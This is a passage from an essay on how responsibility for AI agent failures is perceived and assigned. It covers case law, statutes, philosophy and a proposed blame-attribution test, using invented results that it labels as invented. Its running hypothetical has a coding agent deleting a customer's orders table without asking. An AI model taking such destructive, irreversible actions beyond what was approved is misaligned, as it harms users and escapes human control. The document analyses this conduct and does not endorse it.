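An agent with all four additions could still be indifferent to whether customers lose their orders. It would be a much better product, and the bookseller would have less reason to be angry, but a person would still have to answer for it.

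### Making the responsible people visible

In 2010, a workshop organised by two British research councils drew up five principles for people who design, build and use robots. The fifth is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group compared this to registering a car and suggested that each robot could have a searchable online licence. Joanna Bryson, whom Schwitzgebel credits with half of the original design policy, was a member of the group.

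The fifth principle works well for a robot that has knocked someone over in the street. It needs some adjustment for a coding agent, which has no body to carry a number plate and depends on several companies. The name of the legally responsible company may also not be enough for someone in a hurry, like the bookseller, who needs to know who can look for her backups this afternoon.

The most useful thing Fernhill can give her is a contact who can restore data, approve a refund and switch the agent off. Fernhill shouldn't print a junior engineer's name on every error message, because customers might blame the engineer for decisions that managers made. Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone" when it affects the operators of machines, and it could easily affect a support desk too. It is safer to name a role, such as the head of the recovery team, and have whoever takes the case introduce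 themselves.

The complaint route should start where the failure appears. A button in the deletion message could send Fernhill the incident number and the relevant part of the log, so the bookseller wouldn't have to search the website or get past a chatbot to reach a person. The route shouldn't go through the agent that deleted the table, and it has to work when the agent is down, which is when people are most likely to need it.

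Fernhill can also show who approved what the agent was able to do. In the bookseller's case, the statement might look like this.

| Permission | Who approved it | What the bookseller saw |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's database | The bookseller, during set-up | A list of the tables |
| Delete tables | Fernhill's head of product, as the default setting | One line in the terms of service |
| Delete without asking first | Fernhill's head of product | Nothing |

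Without the last column, Fernhill could write "You gave this agent access to your database", which is true but suggests that the bookseller approved the deletion. A record of permissions could then add to blame leakage by making the bookseller look at fault. A default setting is the company's decision, even if the customer technically accepted it.

These measures only work if the named contact replies. Otherwise, the name is another misleading cue, because it leads people to think that someone is taking responsibility.

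### What the law requires

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known case about a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. It told Moffatt that they could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back and applied after travelling. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was explained on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

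Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

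The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves companies some defences. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a more careful company might have won. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal.

In the same case, Air Canada wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and the tribunal refused the deduction. If Fernhill lets its agent offer credits after a failure, it should make clear that accepting one doesn't end the customer's complaint.

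California has ruled out one version of the "separate entity" argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The agent's confession that the deletion was entirely its own fault would therefore not help Fernhill in a Californian court.

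But the section only stops a company from blaming the machine, and it leaves other defences intact. Fernhill could still dispute what caused the loss, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it, which may bring the agent's autonomy back into the argument indirectly. It could also present evidence that somebody else was at fault, including a bookseller who suffered the loss but had kept no backups.

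Nguyen and colleagues propose a partial remedy for blame leakage: joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This rule lets a victim collect everything they are owed from any one defendant. Suppose a jury divides a $100,000 loss and puts 40% of the fault on the victim, 35% on a user who has no money and 25% on the deployer. If each defendant owes only their own share, the victim gets $25,000. Under the proposed rule, the victim could get $60,000 from the deployer. The rule would protect victims when blame shifts to the user, but they would still lose whatever share is blamed on them.

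The Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, education or credit. When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must divide fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to how much each contributed. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, and using an automated system does not excuse breaking the law.

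The Colorado act also requires much of the visibility a designer should want. A deployer has to keep records for at least three years, which may include version identifiers and logs of changes. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has to describe the system's role in plain language and explain how to find out its name, version and developer. The person can ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

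Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure and review duties, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI might delay it, but as of 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the 1 January date. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. It objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least another twelve months. The act would not help the bookseller, because deleting a table isn't a decision about her job or credit.

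European rules on defective products would not help her much either. A new directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date set by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable under the directive for harm to people, even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses. The directive also covers destroyed data, but not data used for professional purposes, such as a shop's orders.

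The European Commission also proposed a directive specifically on AI liability, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who favours new rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

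Some American legislators want the law to address whether AI systems are sentient as well as who is responsible for the harm they cause. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them legal personhood and hold people and companies responsible for harm the systems cause. A Missouri bill is titled the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". Utah's 2024 law is narrower. It denies AI systems legal personhood but doesn't address whether they are sentient.

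These bills could hold people responsible for what AI systems do without declaring the systems non-sentient. Owners often have to pay when their dogs bite someone, even though dogs can feel pain. California's section 1714.46 places responsibility on people without mentioning minds. A legislature also can't make a system non-sentient by declaring it so. If companies cited such a law to justify chatbots that flatly denied any possibility of feeling, users would get a more confident answer than the evidence supports.

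### Whether a company can stand in for its chatbot's words

Air Canada had to stand by what its chatbot told Moffatt. Many philosophers think chatbots in general should be understood this way, as *proxies* that make statements and promises on behalf of a person or company, who is responsible for them. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Other philosophers doubt that chatbots assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn argue that someone who makes an assertion risks losing credibility, and that this loss can't be bad for a system with no interests.

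Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy view fails for the most sophisticated chatbots, but accepts it for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology.

But Löhr imagines a future "Alexa 2.0" that keeps learning in its owner's home. The manual warns that it may take a year to get things right. The assistant promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and then doesn't. Amazon can check that the program works, but it can't find out why the assistant failed to place the order. In Löhr's view, Amazon hasn't broken any promise of its own, because it sold a learning device that is learning as advertised.

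Yet the owner did receive a promise, and promises are owed to particular people. If you promise to mow a neighbour's lawn, the neighbour can complain about the uncut grass in a way that a passer-by can't. Löhr concludes that there is a "speech act responsibility gap", in which somebody should answer to the owner but no human can. We must therefore either accept that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, or broaden our idea of responsibility so that they can have some, which Löhr prefers.

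But Amazon may still be responsible for some of what it can't control. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games that have led people to harm themselves or others. A novel stays as its author wrote it, while a game's developers can change its rules through updates. Companies have less control over a chatbot's content than novelists or game developers have over theirs, but they choose its initial personality, rule out some topics, monitor how people use it and update it after release. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even though they can't control every output.

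An assistant that is still learning will predictably break some promises. Amazon could have it reply, "I'll try to order this, but please check on the day." If Amazon lets it write "I promise" instead, Amazon is responsible for that choice, even if nobody there can explain the missed order.

Moffatt's claim depended on Air Canada's carelessness, so the law might still give nothing to a customer who relied on a false statement from a carefully tested chatbot. A company could protect such customers by agreeing to honour whatever its chatbot promises, up to a stated amount, so that they have a promise from someone who can keep it.

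Löhr is right that people have to hold a chatbot to its words during a conversation. Philosophers of language describe speakers as keeping a "conversational score", a running record of who has said what. If the coding agent writes that nobody uses the orders table and the bookseller points to a sale from yesterday, the agent should withdraw the claim and stop relying on it. She has no good reason to phone Fernhill about every such mistake. But this kind of responsibility requires only that the agent be consistent and correct its errors, which the bookseller can insist on without resenting it. Once the orders are gone, a correction is not enough, and she needs a person at Fernhill who owes her an answer.

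## Testing a design before and after release

To learn whom its customers blame, Fernhill Software has to show people its error messages and ask them, even if every message names a contact. Nobody seems to have published a test that does this for several wordings of the same error message, but Fernhill could take much of its method from the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues.

### A test in six steps

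1. Write some short scenarios in which the system fails and some in which it succeeds. The company should be mostly at fault in some of the failures, and the user in others.
2. For each scenario, agree how people ought to divide the blame or credit, and write down why. This is the *reference division*. File it with a date before collecting any answers, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results.
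3. Show each participant one version of the interface, chosen at random.
4. Ask how they feel about what happened. Then have them divide 100 points of blame or credit between the system, its deployer and its user.
5. After a failure, have them divide the points again without the system, to see where its share goes.
6. Compare the answers for each version with the reference.

Real incidents are a good source of scenarios, and Nguyen and colleagues mention two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The causes have to vary across scenarios, or a company could game the test. If Fernhill were at fault in every scenario, a message reading "Fernhill is to blame" would score very well, even though it would do badly if the customer had typed the delete command herself.

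The reviewer also has to decide how much participants know. If everyone reads the same account of the incident before seeing a message, any difference between the groups comes from the message. But real customers may know only what they read in the message, and the "only a tool" version hides the loss. Ideally, the reviewer would run the test both with and without the account.

The question should be about blame, because people distinguish blame from causing harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, when a user ordered an AI to hack a bank, participants rated the AI's causal role at 62 out of 100 and its blame at 47. If Fernhill asked who was "responsible", some people would give the coding agent points just for having caused the deletion.

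Because the 100 points are a fixed total, Fernhill could also ask people to rate each party separately, as Carro and Lagnado did. If the contrite message lowers Fernhill's share of the points but not its separate rating, people are blaming the agent as well, without blaming the company any less.

A test like this is fairly cheap. Nguyen and colleagues planned for 200 participants on a budget of $3,000. Carro and Lagnado calculated that they needed 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so testing three messages, with one group for each, would take about 192 people. Detecting a smaller difference would take more people.

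### An invented comparison of three messages

This example and its results are invented. Fernhill tests the contrite, plain and "only a tool" messages on the case of the bookseller's lost orders. In this version, she had also switched off her shop's weekly backup.

The reference gives the agent 0 points, because nothing in its profile justifies holding it to moral demands. Fernhill gets 80 because it let the agent delete tables without asking, and the bookseller gets 20 because of the backup.

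To compare a version with the reference, let $s_i$ be the average share that participants give to party $i$, and $r_i$ its reference share. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i - r_i|$$

The sum counts every misplaced point twice, once where it is missing and once where it was wrongly placed, so half the sum is the number of points that would have to move.

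| Version | Agent | Fernhill | Bookseller | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Contrite | 30 | 45 | 25 | 35 |
| Plain, with a named party | 8 | 70 | 22 | 10 |
| "Only a tool" | 2 | 43 | 55 | 37 |

For the contrite message, the differences are 30, 35 and 5, which add up to 70, and half of that is 35.

The "only a tool" message draws the least blame to the agent but still does worst. A company that measured only the agent's share of the blame would choose this message, and the bookseller would get most of the blame for a decision Fernhill made.

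The contrite message is only two points better, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. But the two messages produce different errors, and the second division helps to show how much that matters. Suppose participants leave out the agent and keep the other two parties' shares in proportion. After the contrite message, Fernhill would get about 64 points and the bookseller 36, which is 16 points from the reference. After the "only a tool" message, Fernhill would get about 44 and the bookseller 56, which is 36 points from the reference. If participants who read the contrite message instead moved the agent's whole share to the bookseller, she would get 55 points, and the apology would have harmed her about as much as the disclaimer.

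Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the participants gave Fernhill all 100 points and the other half gave it 60 and the bookseller 40, the average would match the reference exactly, even though every participant was 20 points away from it. Fernhill should calculate each participant's distance from the reference as well as the average's.

The plain message might not be the cause of a distance of 10, because people can disagree with the scenario's writer about blame whatever the interface looks like. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their weight-loss scenario so that about half the fault would belong to the victim, but once the AI was ruled out, jurors gave him 64% on average. Such disagreement affects every version, so differences between versions are better evidence about wording than any one version's distance.

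The order of the shares is also more reliable than their size. Jurors in the same study answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it could have prevented the harm. When their answers indicated stronger grounds for faulting one party than another, they assigned that party at least as much fault in 84% of pairs. When their answers were identical for two parties, the shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs. If the shares had been shuffled at random, these figures would have been 58% and 27%. In the invented results, only the plain message produces the right order: Fernhill, the bookseller, then the agent. This result would hold even if the reference shares were 70 and 30, or 90 and 10.

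### Why belief and feeling need separate measures

Dividing points mostly measures what people believe about fault, while the extended policy is about what they feel. Schwitzgebel and Sebo use two examples to show how belief and feeling can differ. One is their robot with an expressive face and a label reading "I am not sentient". The other is a sentient system with no face or voice, labelled "I am sentient". Users may believe both labels and still feel for the robot but not for the sentient system.

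Both cases can also arise with responsibility. Suppose Fernhill sends the contrite message with the line "This agent cannot be at fault" underneath. The bookseller may believe the line and give the agent no points, yet still resent the agent or feel it would be unkind to complain after such an apology. Suppose a later agent really can understand a complaint and reconsider, but communicates through a bare text box labelled "This agent can answer for its decisions." She may believe the label, yet never think to ask the agent for a reason.

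There is some evidence that such gaps exist. Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish machines they considered barely aware of what they had done. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) discuss research in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. They propose measuring the gap between how a system's replies feel to users and what users understand about its limits. Neither finding is about resentment after an apology, so that would need a direct test.

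Fernhill could test this with four groups, each seeing either the contrite or the plain message, with or without the label. It should ask about feelings before it asks anyone to divide points, because working out percentages may calm people down. The questions need to separate frustration ("I am annoyed that this happened") from resentment ("I resent the agent for what it did"). If the label reduced the agent's share of the points but left resentment unchanged, it would have corrected only people's beliefs.

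Schwitzgebel and Sebo suspect that some users' feelings would make them doubt the label, in which case their beliefs and feelings would change together. They see this as good news, because a designer would then have one problem to solve instead of two.

People who read about a stranger's lost orders may not feel much. In a more realistic test, participants would do a small paid task with an agent that deletes their work, apparently costing them a bonus. The researchers could then see who asks for the money and whom they ask, before explaining the set-up and paying everyone in full.

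### What existing scales measure

Researchers already have questionnaires about how much agency people see in machines. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) describes one that Banks published in 2019. Its ten items cover *morality*, which is whether the machine seems to have a moral sense, and *dependency*, which is how far it seems to rely on its programming or on human control. Banks defines perceived moral agency as the moral agency people attribute to a machine, whether or not the machine has it.

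The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) lists the items of a newer questionnaire by Trafton and colleagues. People judge whether an entity "has goals" or "can adapt to different situations", and how well it would host a dinner party. None of the items mentions blame or giving reasons.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) measured positive and negative moral agency separately, using six areas of morality such as care, fairness and loyalty. For a chatbot, these scores correlated with Banks's scale at 0.65 and −0.56, so the questionnaires overlap but are not interchangeable. The study also asked about chatbot assistants in general, and Fernhill could do the same to check whether one agent's mistake changes how customers see other companies' agents.

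The measure in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* comes closest to the extended policy's concern because it includes a question about deserving to be held responsible. However, Fernhill would have to report the answer to that question separately instead of averaging it with another.

These scales would help Fernhill explain its results. If the contrite message raised the agent's morality score, that would suggest why the message drew more blame. But a score can't show whether a reaction fits, because the same high score would be accurate for a machine that responded to moral reasons and mistaken about the coding agent. The scales also cover only the machine, so they wouldn't detect a message that misleads people about Fernhill, as the "only a tool" version does.

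A reviewer could fill part of this gap with questions that have known answers. In one item, Trafton and colleagues ask whether an entity "can change their behavior based on how people treat them". Fernhill could ask something more precise: "If you tell this agent that it made a mistake, will it avoid the same mistake with another customer?" For the present agent the answer is no, because its notes cover only one project. The percentage of people who answer yes after each message directly measures how misleading that message is.

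### Four failures to look for

| Failure | How it shows in a test | How it shows after release |
|---|---|---|
| The system absorbs blame | Its share is above the reference, and people rate the company as less to blame | Customers argue with the agent and never contact the company |
| Users get the blame | Their share is above the reference | Customers apologise for their own instructions, or don't ask for a refund |
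| People ignore a capable system's warnings or refusals | They override good warnings as often as bad ones | Logs show harm soon after an overridden warning |
| Thanks turn into unearned trust | People give the system more power after a warm message than after a plain one | Customers switch off approval steps after a friendly exchange |

People will blame users to some extent whatever a company writes. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants found fault with the human user in every scenario they discussed. One said "you can always just walk away", and another said the user "did not give clear parameters". Those who criticised the user's instructions often knew more about AI. If Fernhill tested its messages on its own engineers, they would probably blame customers more than most people would, and Fernhill might mistake this for the effect of a message.

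Ignoring a warning is the opposite mistake to misplaced resentment, because it gives the system too little credit for having a reason. Fernhill could test for this by having the agent refuse to delete a table and give a reason that participants can check. The reason would be sound in half the cases and mistaken in the other half. Sensible users should override the mistaken refusals much more often than the sound ones. If people who see the "only a tool" interface override both equally, while people who see another interface check the reasons first, then the "only a tool" interface is making users miss useful advice. The refusals must be identical in both versions, since people also learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

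Trust is harder to judge because some of it is earned. If the agent recovers the bookseller's orders, she has good reason to think it is competent at recovering data, but much less reason to think it cares about her shop. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies with 3,895 participants, in which people inferred moral competence and even moral motivation from a machine's intelligence, and these inferences affected how much they trusted it. An impressive success could therefore produce unearned trust even without warm wording.

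Fernhill would need to ask about different kinds of trust separately. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people rated a chatbot's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as its moral agency and capacity for moral emotions. The results suggest that no single conversational cue guarantees trust, so "I worked hard on this for you" may be fairly harmless. To find out, Fernhill could show people the same successful recovery with either that sentence or "This took eleven attempts", then ask whether they would let the agent delete tables without approval next time.

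Success scenarios also need their own reference. People apportion praise and blame within groups differently, as the title of *Praise many blame fewer* indicates, so Fernhill can't reuse 0, 80 and 20. The list of parties may have to change too. If the orders survived because an engineer insisted on backups or a volunteer wrote good documentation, a test that leaves those people out can't show whether the message deprived them of credit.

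### Who should set the reference

A company shouldn't set the reference on its own. Ungless and colleagues discuss "agency laundering", in which companies use algorithms to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for. A company could do the same by choosing a convenient reference. A small panel made up mostly of outsiders would be better. It might include an engineer who has read the logs, a lawyer, a philosopher who knows the disputes about machine responsibility, and a few customers.

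The panel could start from the yes-or-no questions that Nguyen and colleagues took from the Path Model of Blame. For harm that nobody intended, the questions are whether a party caused it, had an obligation to prevent it, and was able to prevent it. Fernhill meets all three conditions. The bookseller contributed to the loss and could have prevented it, but her obligation to guard against Fernhill's agent is weaker. The answers therefore place more blame on Fernhill than on her, but the panel would have to choose the figures of 80 and 20 by judgement. The agent caused the deletion and could have checked the table first, but the theories differ on whether it could have had an obligation.

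Taking the reference from a public survey would defeat the purpose, though it would be simpler. If the right division were whatever most people chose, no interface could mislead most people. Lima and colleagues treat the public as an important party to decisions about responsibility. They cite a worry that law which departs too far from ordinary ideas of responsibility becomes unfamiliar to the people it governs, but they also cite researchers who warn against building the public's harmful and irrational biases into regulation. Customers on the panel can help decide how much care a shopkeeper should take of her own data. They are no better placed than anyone else to say whether the agent responds to moral reasons, which has to be checked with tests and logs.

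When the panel can't agree, it should report a range instead of a compromise figure. Suppose, in the invented example, that some members think the deletion expressed the agent's own indifference and give the agent 10 points of disapproval, leaving Fernhill with 70 and the bookseller with 20. A compromise of 5 points for the agent would represent nobody's view. The contrite message is 25 to 35 points from the two references, the plain message 2 to 10, and the "only a tool" message 35 to 37. The plain message is closest under either reference, so Fernhill can choose it without settling the dispute.

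The dispute could matter if the agent were more capable. If some members gave the agent 40 points, Fernhill 40 and the bookseller 20, the same results for the contrite message would be 10 points away from that split, and those for the plain message would be 32 points away. The better message would then depend on which members were right about the agent, so Fernhill should publish both results and explain what the members disagree about. The "only a tool" message would still come last, at 38 points away.

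This range reflects the panel's disagreement about what people ought to think. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty from surveying only 192 people, but not the panel's disagreement.

Customers also differ, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo say a designer can either aim at the average reaction or assess particular people or groups and adjust the design for each. Tailored designs are more precise but harder to build, and users may find them invasive. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest starting with one design for everyone. Fernhill could do that and still report results separately for people who rarely use AI, since a message that works on average may mislead them badly.

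### What complaints and incident reports add

Complaints after release come from people who have lost something real and whom nobody has prompted to consider three parties. Fernhill can sort these complaints by whom the customer blames, as well as by the kind of failure they point to, and compare the pattern with the test results. If the plain message did well in the test but customers keep writing "I know I should have been clearer", something in the product that the test scenarios missed is leading customers to blame themselves.

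Complaints can fall even when failures don't, so Fernhill should count the deletions in its logs and work out what proportion led to a complaint. It should also phone some customers who lost data but never complained, because they are likely to include people who blame themselves.

Public incident reports are mainly useful as a source of new test scenarios, since they cover failures that Fernhill hasn't had yet. If another company's agent emails a customer's private files to a stranger, Fernhill can write a version of that incident and test its own messages before it has a similar failure. The reports also show how journalists and other outsiders describe failures, but they can't show how common a failure is, because dramatic cases are more likely to attract attention.

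Fernhill should also repeat the test when it replaces the language model or gives the agent a longer memory. The old reference of zero depended on what the old agent could do, so the panel has to look at the new agent's profile before anyone reuses that reference.
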